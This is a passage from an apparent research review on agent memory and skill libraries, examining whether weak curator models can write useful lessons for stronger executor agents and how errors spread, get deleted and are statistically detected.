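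Bad retrieval doesn't fully explain the losses, since Opus 4.8 stayed five points below its baseline even with the labelled case. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet 5. Its loss in the last column equals two tasks, the same number that were counted as failures there because the pool lacked their labelled trajectories.

The comparison uses only one run per model. The main conditions were repeated only with Sonnet 4.5, which solved 23, 26 and 25 tasks without memory and 27, 29 and 26 with full REM. The average gain was 2.7 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 22% of the time. Cost fell by 17%, which is a more dependable benefit.

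Opus 4.8's drop of eight tasks is larger than the spread between Sonnet 4.5's repeated runs, but its significance depends on how many tasks changed in each direction, which the published totals don't show. If Opus 4.8 lost ten tasks and gained two, chance would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time, compared with 12% if it lost fourteen and gained six (own calculation). A single lucky baseline run could also make all four memory scores look like losses. However, four of the baseline attempts ended in errors and counted as failures, so the baseline may be too low, if anything.

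### Displaced reasoning or inherited mistakes?

Chen and colleagues think the document displaces reasoning the strong agent would have done better alone. Suppose a document names the file and root cause of a related bug. This may save a weaker agent twenty turns of searching, but a stronger agent that would have traced the new bug to its source may instead start from the named file and patch a symptom.

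The experiment doesn't test this directly. The study measured how much of the document agents used, but only for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.8 averaged 24.5 turns without memory, 25.6 with the document and 32.5 with the labelled case, so it doesn't appear to have cut its exploration short, though it may have explored the wrong things.

The losses could also come from mistakes in the stored experience. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) produced the trajectories in *SWE Context Bench* by running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and deliberately didn't check whether its repairs worked. Some of the documents may therefore present a wrong diagnosis as the root cause. Zhu and colleagues warn that even with the right case, an agent can copy steps that the original agent later had to correct.

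The reversal could even appear if every model responded to the memory in the same way. Let p be the share of tasks an agent solves alone, r the share of its failures that the memory rescues, and s the share of its successes that the memory spoils:

change = r(1 − p) − s · p

Suppose the library rescues 8% of an agent's failures (r) and spoils 12% of its successes (s). An agent that solves 20% of tasks alone then gains 4 percentage points, while one that solves 50% loses 2, because the stronger agent has more successes to spoil and fewer failures to rescue. A library that helps weak models and hurts strong ones therefore isn't by itself evidence of displaced reasoning, though Opus 4.8's larger loss would need some further explanation.

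The result is relevant to weak curators only to the extent that the curator was weaker than the reader. The experience came from Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than the three strongest readers, but Chen and colleagues don't name the model that wrote the documents. They name Claude Sonnet 4 only for an automatic procedure that designs the form, and the repair runs used a hand-written form. The experiment is therefore evidence about inheriting a weaker model's experience, but it can't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of a weak writer.

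Sonnet 5 did gain from a weaker model's lessons in the banking study. The difference may be that an agent can't work out a bank's rules by reasoning alone, whereas a strong agent can often work out the cause of a bug from the code.

The software around the agent seems to matter too. When Zhu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a summary of the right case, its score on the same 99 tasks rose from 26.3% to 34.3%. Chen and colleagues tried this with their own agent and got 23.2% both with and without the summary. On the larger version of the benchmark, the right summaries raised the scores of all five models that Zhu and colleagues tested by 1.1 to 5.3 points. None solved more than 23% of the tasks unaided, so they were all below the level at which REM's losses appeared.

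### Skills that don't change

An old library can also fail because its skills no longer fit the work. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 30 families of six tasks, from code repair to scheduling. An agent could learn from the first three tasks in each family, then attempted the other three with its library frozen. These test tasks placed the familiar procedure inside a broader request, included a tempting shortcut or required several skills at once.

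In one set of conditions, ten models started with the same skills, which people had edited to cover each basic procedure but leave known gaps. The table compares the models' scores on the 90 test tasks with their scores without skills.

| Treatment of the starting skills | Average change | Models better / same / worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left fixed | −2.4 points | 2 / 1 / 7 |
| Revised after failed learning tasks | −0.7 points | 3 / 4 / 3 |
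| Revised after every learning task | +0.8 points | 4 / 3 / 3 |

With fixed skills, the average model completed about two fewer tasks out of 90. Frequent revision made little difference on average, but it raised GPT-5.4 from 33.3% to 40.0%. Part of the harm from fixed skills presumably comes from the library's deliberate gaps. A library left unrevised for a year will also have gaps, though they may cause fewer problems.

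The losses from fixed skills differ from REM's pattern, and stale guidance can evidently hurt a weak model too. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest unaided score, 26.7%, and lost the most, 7.8 points. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest unaided score, 38.9%, and lost 3.3 points.

More frequent revision didn't always help either. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its own skills and later made a second attempt at its learning tasks. It solved 53.3% of them when it had revised the skills only after failures, but 41.1% when it had revised them after every task. Lei and colleagues think that constant updates fill a library with details from single episodes. Forcing the models to add scripts and reference files didn't reliably help, and with such a library Gemini 3 Flash fell from 35.6% to 27.8% on the test tasks.

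Agents that read shortened records of past attempts, but no skills, averaged 37.6% on the test tasks, the best of any condition. Agents without any memory averaged 34.7% (own calculation from the published table). When an executor is upgraded, the old records may therefore be more useful to it than the old skills.

*SkillForge* (2026) describes the same kind of decline in a model that improves while using a library, and calls it "delayed obsolescence". Skills that once helped the model began to interfere with it, mostly by holding it to a rigid procedure. This supports the displacement account, but the experiments cover only a 7-billion-parameter model, with one training run per configuration. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) makes the related point that a static library preserves its author's standard for what works while models, tools and tasks change.

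### Rewriting the library for each model

If a library suits one model better than another, the obvious response to a model upgrade is to rewrite the library. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first tested how much the fit matters by giving four Qwen3 models the same household-task advice at three levels of detail. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models did best with the most detailed version, the 4-billion model with the middle version, and the 8-billion model with no advice.

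Yu and colleagues read the 8-billion-parameter model's trajectories and found that it often solved tasks through short, direct chains of actions, but explored and deliberated too much when given the skills. This is closer to direct evidence of displaced reasoning than anything in the REM experiment, and the model is neither the strongest nor the weakest of the four.

Their remedy, MASA, searches for a version of the library that suits a given target model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, reads the target model's failures and a profile of its strengths and weaknesses, then rewrites the skills. For general skills, MASA keeps a rewrite only if it improves the target model's performance. For each type of task, it explores several lines of revision in parallel and spends more attempts on the promising ones. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld.

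| Executor | No skills | Shared library | One rewrite by DeepSeek | MASA's search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 20.0 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 65.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter model lost seven points with the shared library and gained almost 26 with its own version of it. A single rewrite by DeepSeek, which had the model's profile but couldn't test anything, left the model below its no-memory baseline. A strong curator that knows which model it is writing for can still get the advice wrong if it never sees the advice in use.

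A better fit explains only part of these gains, because the search also uses new failures and can add lessons that the old library lacked and that might have helped any of the four models. The search needs hundreds or thousands of automatically checked attempts for each model, which would be expensive with a commercial model.

Yu and colleagues also trained a small curator to do the rewriting in one pass. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on libraries that the search had found, then had it rewrite skills for three types of household task it had not been trained on. For the three larger executors, its versions beat DeepSeek's single rewrites by 7.4 to 13.2 points. When its training examples came only from shopping and question answering, the advantage shrank to about 3 points. A small curator can therefore serve a larger agent well, at least when it learns from examples that took a stronger model and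 many trials to produce.

### How a wrong lesson reproduces itself

Replacing or deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence. Suppose a lesson in the library tells agents to sort the price list before any lookup. Sorting makes the faulty VLOOKUP formula work, but it breaks other formulas that refer to the list by row number. An agent sorts the list and gets the right total. The curator then reads this successful trajectory and writes a new lesson that recommends sorting. The new lesson stays in the library even if somebody later deletes the original.

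A lesson shapes an agent's trajectory, which then becomes evidence for another lesson. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. Deleting the first lesson doesn't change the stored trajectory or the lessons that came from it.

The loop depends on agents following what they read. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled one in memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, even if the stored output was wrong. They ran their main experiments with GPT-4o mini but found similar patterns with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are stronger, so a more capable model won't necessarily ignore an incorrect example.

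Their agents answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and classified network attacks. Each began with a small memory and followed one of four rules for adding its own attempts to that memory. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Agent | Add nothing | Add everything | Add what a language model approves | Add what matches the known answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
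| Health records | 16.9 | 13.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| Driving | 40.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 50.9 |
| Network attacks | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 63.3 |

All three agents did worse when they added everything to memory than when they added nothing, though only barely on network attacks. Adding only what the language model approved helped a great deal with health records, but it left the driving agent worse off than adding nothing.

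To isolate the spread of errors, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving runs but replaced the agent's own path with the true path in every example it retrieved. When the agent kept everything, or whatever the language model approved, its score fell further and further behind this error-free version. With strict selection, it started behind but caught up after roughly 2,000 tasks. These memories held whole past attempts, so the result shows how errors spread by imitation. Written lessons add another step at which a curator can catch or introduce a mistake.

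Wang and colleagues tested written guidance more directly, by letting an agent write guidance from stored trajectories before a task. One version of the system then discarded the guidance, and the other kept it for later tasks. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7% of tasks when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. With no memory, it succeeded in 29.3%. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a much stronger agent on these tasks, succeeded in 96.0% when it discarded its guidance and 92.7% when it kept it.

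Old guidance can hurt even when it doesn't reproduce errors, for example if it is irrelevant to the new task. Wang and colleagues therefore also traced each lesson back to the lessons that were in context when its source trajectory was produced. They flagged a lesson if agents did at least five points worse when they retrieved it. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents fail them often and keep retrieving related lessons for them. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many lessons were in each group.

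Encountering a wrong lesson once may do little damage. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The difference between 23% and 20% is about one task, so the main harm was missing the improvement that correct skills gave.

### Can deletion keep up?

A curator can offset new errors by deleting old lessons, but only if it deletes wrong ones faster than right ones. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Each round adds 10 lessons, of which 3.5 on average are wrong, and the curator deletes 20% of the wrong lessons and 5% of the right ones. The library stops changing when deletions equal additions:

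wrong = 3.5 / 0.20 = 17.5

right = 6.5 / 0.05 = 130

About 12% of the library is then wrong, compared with 35% of new lessons. If the curator can't tell right lessons from wrong ones and deletes 5% of each, the library settles at 70 wrong lessons and 130 right ones, so 35% are still wrong. Deleting 10% of each halves the library but still leaves 35% wrong. The deletion rates affect the final mix only through their ratio.

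Error reproduction makes the task harder. Suppose every ten wrong lessons in the library lead to one more wrong lesson per round. The number of wrong lessons then settles at 3.5 / (0.20 − 0.10) = 35, twice as many as without reproduction. If every ten led to two more, the number would keep growing despite the deletions. Nobody has measured this rate, and Wang and colleagues say their audit can't measure it.

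Deletion can even do harm when the judge is poor. Xiong and colleagues had their agents delete records that had led to poor results over several uses. Deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were judged against known answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them, because the model sometimes threw out good examples. The model had also chosen which records to add, so its misjudgements affected both what was added and what was deleted.

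Deleting skills based on real feedback can work in a small library. *Selm* (2026) tracks a library that starts with five skills on SpreadsheetBench, with Qwen3-30B as the executor. Adding five more skills left accuracy on a selection set at 17.5%. In the next round, the system added two skills and marked down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Because both changes happened in the same round, the gain may not all come from marking down the four skills.

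Upgrading the executor can turn right lessons into wrong ones. Suppose the library in the illustration has settled at 130 right lessons and 17.5 wrong ones when a stronger executor arrives, and 26 of the right lessons now hurt its performance. The wrong share rises from 12% to 29%. If the curator identifies those 26 lessons as wrong and deletes them at 20% per round, half are gone after about three rounds. If it still classifies them as right, losing half takes about fourteen rounds.

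Scores based on past success can hide the problem. Suppose a skill makes no difference to the outcome, and its search weight is calculated as in Zep's service, with k set to 4 and one supporting attempt. After 20 uses by an executor that succeeds 30% of the time, the weight is (2 + 6) / 24, or 0.33. After 20 uses by one that succeeds 60% of the time, it is (2 + 12) / 24, or 0.58. The skill scores higher only because a better agent used it.

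Comparing each executor's results with and without a skill would correct this, but the difference alone isn't enough to decide whether to delete the skill. A gain of zero could mean that the model succeeds 95% of the time either way, or only 5%. *Beyond Gain* (2026) therefore recommends checking the model's score without the skill, and retiring the skill if the model can do the task unaided. On SkillsBench, a benchmark for agent skills, this rule removed skills with no detectable loss in performance. The result applies only to the model tested, so a company that serves three models from one library needs to evaluate every skill separately for each model.

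## How can a cheap curator be made to serve a stronger agent?

Testing every skill on every model takes many runs, so it would help if the curator made fewer mistakes in the first place. The most direct way to reduce them is to train the curator on the results of its own edits. A small model may never solve the executor's tasks, but it can still learn which kinds of notes tend to precede success.

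### Training on the executor's results

The SkillOS experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro beat an untrained small curator had a second half. Ouyang and colleagues also trained the small curator, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's choices more likely if they lead to a high score. A training step works like this:

1. The system picks a group of related tasks, such as ALFWorld tasks that all involve heating something, and starts with an empty library.
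2. A frozen executor, also Qwen3-8B, attempts the first task. The curator reads the trajectory and edits the library, and the executor attempts the next task with the new version. They continue in this way to the end of the group.
3. The system runs the whole sequence eight times. The curator makes different edits each time, so the eight libraries grow apart.
4. Each sequence gets a reward, from which the system subtracts the average of the eight. Training makes the edits in above-average sequences more likely and the edits in below-average ones less likely.

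The reward is

r = r_task + 1.0 · r_calls + 0.1 · r_quality + 0.05 · r_short

The first term, r_task, is the share of tasks the executor solves, excluding the first, which it attempts without any skills. The second, r_calls, is the share of the curator's edit commands that run without error. The third, r_quality, is a larger model's score for how useful the curator's edits look; the larger model is Qwen3-32B. The last, r_short, is the average of 1 − (length of the library / length of the curator's input), and it discourages the curator from copying whole trajectories into the library.

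Suppose a group has five tasks. In one sequence, the executor solves three of the last four, every command runs, the judge gives the skills 0.6, and the library is a fifth as long as the input. The reward is 0.75 + 1 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 1.85. In another sequence, the judge gives 0.9 but the executor solves only two of the four. If the rest is unchanged, the reward is 0.5 + 1 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 1.63. The higher score from the judge can't make up for the lost task, because it adds only 0.03 while the lost task takes away 0.25.

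The table gives success rates on 140 ALFWorld tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Executor | No memory | Untrained 8B curator | Gemini 2.5 Pro as curator | Trained 8B curator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.5 | 59.8 | 63.6 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 70.7 | 79.3 | 80.2 |

With Gemini as the executor, training the small curator added 9.5 points and brought it roughly level with Gemini as curator. The small curator's 0.9-point lead is about one task in 140, less than the run-to-run variation of about three points. It was trained only with Qwen3-8B as the executor, so what it learned carried over to a much stronger one. Gemini had no training as a curator, and Ouyang and colleagues didn't test how much training would have helped it.

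With the small executor, Gemini was a worse curator than the untrained small model by 2.4 points. That gap could easily be noise, but Gemini also did worse on a shopping benchmark (13.2% against 13.6%) and on mathematics and science questions (67.4% against 68.9%). When Gemini was also the executor, it was the better curator on all three. Ouyang and colleagues think a strong model's skills may not suit what a small executor can do. For a company with a strong executor, these results favour a strong curator unless the company can train a small one.

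Training took 16 H100 GPUs about three days for ALFWorld, or 1,150 GPU-hours, and five days for the shopping tasks. It also relied on larger models. Removing the judge's score from the reward lowered the small executor's success rate from 61.2% to 58.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the mathematics training problems so that the system could group related ones. The grouping seems to matter more than the judge, since training on tasks in random order gave 57.3%. However, the full system's score varied by 4.6 points between runs, so neither drop is certain.

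The training also changed what the curator wrote. At first it nearly always inserted new skills, and it mostly added general tips to old ones. Later it revised existing skills much more often and added instructions on how to handle failures and when to depart from the usual procedure. Such specific content also made skills more useful in SkillLens, where it came from criteria based on measured results.

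### One curator for several executors

Xiong and Tan used the SkillOS training in their test of mismatched curators and executors. These are the success rates on ALFWorld, averaged over its six types of task. (The test set and the averaging differ from those in SkillOS, so the scores aren't comparable with the ones above.)

| Executor | No memory | Curator trained with Qwen3-8B | Curator trained with Qwen3-32B | Curator trained with GPT-OSS-120B | EASE |
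| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.6 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 41.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3 | 57.8 | 66.3 | 61.2 | 69.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.9 | 59.6 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 73.1 |

Across ALFWorld and two other benchmarks, a curator did 2.3 to 10.0 points worse when it was trained with a different executor from the one it later served. These mismatched curators usually still helped, and only two of their 18 results were below the no-memory baseline. Both came from giving the smallest executor the curator trained with the largest. No executor fell below its baseline when it used a curator trained with a weaker one. SkillOS's good result with Gemini fits this pattern, but it might have been several points higher if the curator had been trained with Gemini.

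Training a new curator for every new executor would recover those points, but it would take a lot of training. EASE instead trains one 8B curator with all three executors and gives it a profile of the current executor's behavior over the last 16 tasks. After each task, ordinary code updates the profile from the logs. It records how often the environment rejects the executor's actions, how the executor recovers from failures, whether it loses track of where it has been, how many steps it takes, which kinds of error it makes, and how it uses skills. If the logs lack the data for one of these, the profile marks it as unavailable instead of recording a zero. An executor that often attempts impossible actions might get skills that list what to check first, while one that rarely does so might get shorter skills.

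The profile and a brief description of the executor model take up about 250 tokens. With neither, a curator trained on the same three executors scored 7.5 to 9.5 points below the full system on ALFWorld, and also did worse than each executor's specialist curator. Adding only the description recovered 1.8 to 4.6 points, while adding only the profile brought the curator within half a point of the full system. The curator evidently benefits much more from knowing what an executor does than which model it is.

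SkillOS gives every edit in a sequence the same credit, even if the executor never sees the edited skill again. EASE trains only on edits that pass two tests. The first is whether a later search returned the edited skill, or would have returned the old version if the curator had left it alone. The second part of that condition allows a deletion to earn credit. The other test is whether the executor then behaved differently from usual. For each training task, Xiong and Tan ran the executor four times without skills and compared the sequences of actions:

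D = (average distance from the skill-free runs) − (average distance between the skill-free runs)

The distance between two sequences is the number of actions that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. If a run with skills differs from the skill-free runs by 0.40 on average, and the skill-free runs differ from one another by 0.25 on average, D is 0.15. An edit passes if D exceeds 0.05 on at least one later task whose search it affected.

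The tests only remove edits that probably made no difference. The reward for the whole sequence still determines whether training encourages the edits that remain. A high D doesn't mean that the skill helped, or even that this edit caused the change, because the executor read other skills too. Training without the tests lowered performance by 4.8 to 6.5 points. The search test alone recovered 3.5 to 4.4 of those points, and adding the behaviour test recovered another 1.3 to 2.1. Keeping the same share of edits at random did no better than keeping them all.

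EASE's 8B curator learned from weak agents but also helped three much stronger models that took no part in its training. Averaged over the three benchmarks, it raised Kimi K2.6 from 60.2 to 69.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash from 63.1 to 71.9 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 66.7 to 75.1. None of the training executors scored above 43.5 without memory.

More than half of that gain doesn't depend on the profile. The best of the ordinary SkillOS curators reached 65.6, 69.2 and 73.0 with the same three models, although these scores overstate their performance because Xiong and Tan picked the best curator for each benchmark after seeing the results. EASE's remaining lead is 2.1 to 3.8 points. In a separate check, changing only the order of 120 ALFWorld tasks moved the score by up to 3.3 points. None of the comparisons used a strong model as the curator, so they don't show whether Gemini 3.5 Flash would have done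 better with notes from a model of its own class.

The curator has to keep working after the library has filled up. Xiong and Tan stopped all edits after 64 tasks and compared scores on the next 70. Freezing the library lowered scores by 5.9 points for Qwen3-8B, 3.7 for Qwen3-32B and 2.4 for GPT-OSS-120B. Freezing only the profile while edits continued lowered them by 3.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points, respectively. The stronger executors lost less, but three models are too few to show that this trend would continue with even stronger ones.

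EASE needs less hardware than full training because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. But with its settings, training would take about 154,000 task attempts (60 updates, each with 32 groups, eight sequences per group and ten tasks per sequence). That is affordable with open models and short household tasks, but using a commercial model as the training executor would probably cost far more than using a strong curator for years.

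### Better evidence for a weak model

A weak curator can also improve without training if it gets more informative trajectories. In *ContraMem* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), three models attempt the same tasks. A model then compares their attempts, finds the decision that separated success from failure and writes a lesson about it. If every attempt failed, it may write a warning but not a recipe for success.

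In Deng and colleagues' tests on AppWorld, a weak curator clearly helped a much stronger agent. GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest of the three agents, did both the comparing and the curating, though it solved only 25.2% of the harder test set without memory. The library raised DeepSeek-V3.1 from 51.2% to 76.2% on the ordinary test set and from 56.8% to 70.0% on the harder one. When DeepSeek curated a library from its own attempts, it reached only 56.0% and 64.3% on the two sets.

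The weak curator had better material, though, because it could compare three models' attempts at each task, while DeepSeek had only its own. Deng and colleagues didn't test DeepSeek as the curator of all three models' attempts. A small company may not be able to copy the method cheaply, because it requires paying for two extra attempts at each training task.

In *Weak-for-Strong*, Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5-Coder family to write workflows, which are Python programs that call a stronger model one or more times to answer a question. The system runs each workflow on validation questions and gives the small model the accuracy and some wrong answers. The small model then revises the workflow, for ten rounds in all. In training, a workflow received a reward of 1 if it beat every earlier one, 0.5 if it beat only the last one, and 0 otherwise.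 Training took one GPU-hour and used 212 recorded sequences of attempts.

With GPT-4o-mini answering the questions, the small model's workflows scored 76.6% on a hard set of school mathematics problems. The best workflow from two methods that used GPT-4o as the designer scored 52.5%, and the same framework without the training scored 60.6%. On a Python programming test, the training made little difference (86.8% against 86.0%). On HumanEval, another programming test, which was not used in training, the search and final test together cost $0.90 in API fees, excluding the cost of running the small model, compared with $1.30 and $20.90 for the GPT-4o designers.

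This is indirect evidence about curators, because a workflow isn't a lesson from experience. One of the small model's mathematics workflows has the strong model translate the problem into English, write several programs to solve it and take a majority vote. A model can design such a workflow without being able to solve the problem, but it needs a score to show which design worked. Nie and colleagues point out that their executors were not the strongest models at the time, that the gap between designer and executor may widen, and that long agent tasks may need other methods.

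### Removing and testing lessons

A more cautious remedy is to let the weak curator propose lessons freely but admit fewer of them. Deng and colleagues tested this by building two libraries from the same proposed lessons. They added every lesson to the first. For the second, a curator could add a lesson, patch an old one, merge the two, narrow the conditions for using it, or do nothing. The second library had 205 task-level lessons, compared with 273 in the first. GPT-5.5 solved 115 of 160 new tasks with the second library and 104 with the first.

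Six of the eleven extra successes came on tasks that required a series of changes in simulated applications. The executor could read at most three of these lessons at the start of a task, and in the first library, several near-copies of the same lesson could take up those places. Pruning therefore helps here even if every lesson is correct. But a gain of 11 tasks in 160 could be luck, and the curator never tested a lesson before deciding what to do with it.

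*SkillOpt* does test changes to a skill before accepting them, using held-out tasks. An optimizer model reads batches of trajectories and proposes a few changes to a single skill, and the executor tries them on these tasks. Rejected changes go into a list that the optimizer reads before its next proposal, so that it doesn't repeat them. The final score comes from a separate set of tasks.

Few proposals are accepted. In six runs with GPT-5.5 in both roles, the finished skills contained between one and four accepted edits. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about office documents, the score rose from 33.1% to 72.1% with a single accepted edit. Each run used between 21 million and 214 million tokens. The main ablations don't show how much of the gain comes from testing, because they remove the limit on edits, the list of rejected changes and a slower kind of update, but not the gate.

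The experiments also provide little evidence about weak optimizers for strong executors. With GPT-5.4 mini and nano as executors, an optimizer of the same size achieved 56% to 74% of the gain that GPT-5.5 achieved as optimizer, but no optimizer in that comparison was paired with an executor stronger than itself. In principle, the gate should protect a strong executor from a weak optimizer's worst edits, because it tests the edits on the strong executor. The gate still needs a reliable way to score the tasks, as Microsoft's article on *SkillOpt* notes.

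A higher average can hide new failures. Suppose an edit fixes ten tasks and breaks nine that the executor could already do. The score rises by one task, and the gate accepts the edit. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia et al., 2026) found that edits accepted by SkillOpt's gate broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks that the executor had previously solved, depending on the model and benchmark. The gate also accepts edits that score well by chance. If a system tries twenty useless edits on a small, noisy set of tasks, one of them will probably appear to help.

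Their replacement compares the old and new skill task by task, counts wins and losses, and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a result at least that one-sided. An edit with eight wins and no losses passes, because a coin would do that well only once in 256 tries. An edit with five wins and three losses fails, because a coin would do at least that well 36% of the time. A stricter setting counts each loss as more than one win. The new gate broke a smaller share of solved tasks than SkillOpt's in 19 of 20 settings and the same share in the other, and final scores rose by 8.7 points on average. However, the test controls the risk only for a single edit, and the system reuses the same validation tasks for every edit, so some edits will still pass by luck in a long run.

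Even a real gain on the practice tasks may not carry over to new ones. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 21 skills that had improved on their training tasks. Five kept the whole improvement on new tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. The skills that carried over badly often contained details that should vary between tasks, such as column names and output files, or a rule for every task that was based on the fix for one failure.

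A language model that read the finished skills ranked them in the same order as the test results in 86% of pairs, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4 in SkillLens. Signs of overfitting, such as a fixed column name, are easy to see in a skill's text, whereas the SkillLens judge had to guess which good advice an agent lacked. So having a model read the skills first might remove the most obviously overfitted lessons before an executor tests the rest.

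### Keeping the raw trajectories

All of these methods would work better if a company could apply them to old experience as well as new, which requires keeping the trajectories. Deng and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much this could help. They gave four methods the same pool of trajectories from three models, then had GPT-5.5 attempt 120 new tasks using what each method produced.

| Use of the trajectories | Success rate |
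| --- | --- |
| No memory | 37.5 |
| Agentic Context Engineering's playbook | 44.2 |
| Retrieving the raw trajectories | 45.8 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 47.5 |
| ContraMem | 77.5 |

The same records added between 7 and 40 points, depending on what the curator made of them. A company that had built one of the weaker libraries and discarded the trajectories could not use them to build a better one. The size of ContraMem's lead is less certain, because Deng and colleagues designed ContraMem and had to adapt the other methods to a new benchmark.

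An archive is meant for curators, and giving it directly to an executor seems to work poorly. In the REM experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the raw record of a related bug repair. It solved no more tasks than it did without memory, cost 70% more, and stopped after an average of 50 turns instead of 70. A short document based on the same record did slightly better. In SkillEvolBench, however, shortened records of past attempts did better than skills, so a light edit may be enough.

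Raw records are cheap to store and to curate again. They average about 111,000 tokens, which is less than half a megabyte of plain text, so 100,000 of them would fit on a memory stick. Chen and colleagues strip out the results of tool calls, which makes a record about fifteen times shorter, before a model reads it and fills in the form. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, processing all 300 records in their pool with the executor's own model would cost about as much as 4 to 10 bug repairs (own calculation), so a company could afford to do it every time it bought a better curator.

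The archive has weaknesses that no curator can fix. It lacks any method that the old agents didn't discover, and records from old software may describe menus and functions that no longer exist. Trajectories also contain names, addresses and account details. Deng and colleagues replaced these with placeholders before any model read the records. A company would have to do the same with its own archive, and a careless replacement could remove the detail that made an attempt fail.

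Some of the writing for a library could also wait until a task arrives. Piao and colleagues keep only a guide on how to write skills and have a model write a new skill for each task, which gave the highest scores on all six of their benchmarks. This avoids fixed column names, but the writer has to run once per task instead of once per lesson.

### The price of checking

The REM experiment suggests that a company switching to a cheap curator would need many runs to tell whether its library still helps. With Sonnet 4.5, the experiment compared 297 pairs of runs with and without memory. Memory turned 20 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures, a net gain of 2.7 points that chance could explain.

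Suppose that these rates are the true ones. The number of pairs required for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, at the usual 5% level, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (w + l) / (w − l)²

where w is the share of pairs that the memory wins and l the share it loses. Here w is 20/297, or 0.067, and l is 12/297, or 0.040, so

n = 7.84 × 0.108 / 0.027² ≈ 1,160

(The last step uses unrounded values.) That is about four times as many pairs as Chen and colleagues ran, and nearly twelve full passes through their benchmark in each condition.

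Chen and colleagues measure cost in tokens weighted by the model's relative prices, so an output token counts as five input tokens and a cached token as a tenth of an input token. An attempt used 452,000 of these units without memory and 374,000 with it. The 1,160 pairs would use about 960 million units, or roughly $2,900 at an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens. A different price would change the cost of the check and the savings below in the same proportion.

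The saving from a cheap curator is tiny by comparison. If the executor's own model wrote the REM documents, each would cost 5,000 to 13,000 units, or 1.5 to 4 cents, while the repair costs about $1.12. Even a free curator would have to process 75,000 to 190,000 trajectories before the savings covered one check. If the strong model had to read every trajectory in full, the saving per trajectory would be larger and would cover the check after about 8,500 trajectories.

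In this setting, a strong curator adds only 1% to 3% to the cost of a repair. The memory cut that cost by 17%, so a curator whose documents saved the executor a few more turns could easily offset its higher price. The case for a cheap curator is stronger when tasks are short. In the EASE experiments, the curator used 19% to 29% of all tokens, and a company paying the executor's price for those tokens would have a good reason to look for a cheaper curator.

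Comparing two curators directly takes even more runs, because they probably differ less from each other than memory does from no memory. If the gap is half as large and just as many tasks change, the check needs four times as many pairs, or about 4,700. Checking single lessons this way is infeasible for a library of any size. EASE's own comparison of edits shows the difficulty. Undoing a sample of edits suggested that each had added 2.67 points with EASE and 1.67 with the ordinary curators, but these are net gains of only 16 and 10 tasks over 600 paired runs for each method.

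A company with plenty of ordinary work can avoid most of the extra runs by withholding the library from a random half of its tasks. Detecting a gain as large as REM's this way takes about 8,400 tasks, because comparing different tasks is noisier than comparing the same task with and without the library. But the company would have done those tasks anyway. It still has to check whether each one succeeded, and if the library turns out to be good, it loses the benefit on the half done without it.

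Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. If Opus 4.8's drop of eight tasks in REM came from ten losses and two wins, and those rates are typical, about 150 pairs would be enough to detect the harm. Checking for harm of that size after a model upgrade would take about an eighth as many runs as confirming REM's small gain.
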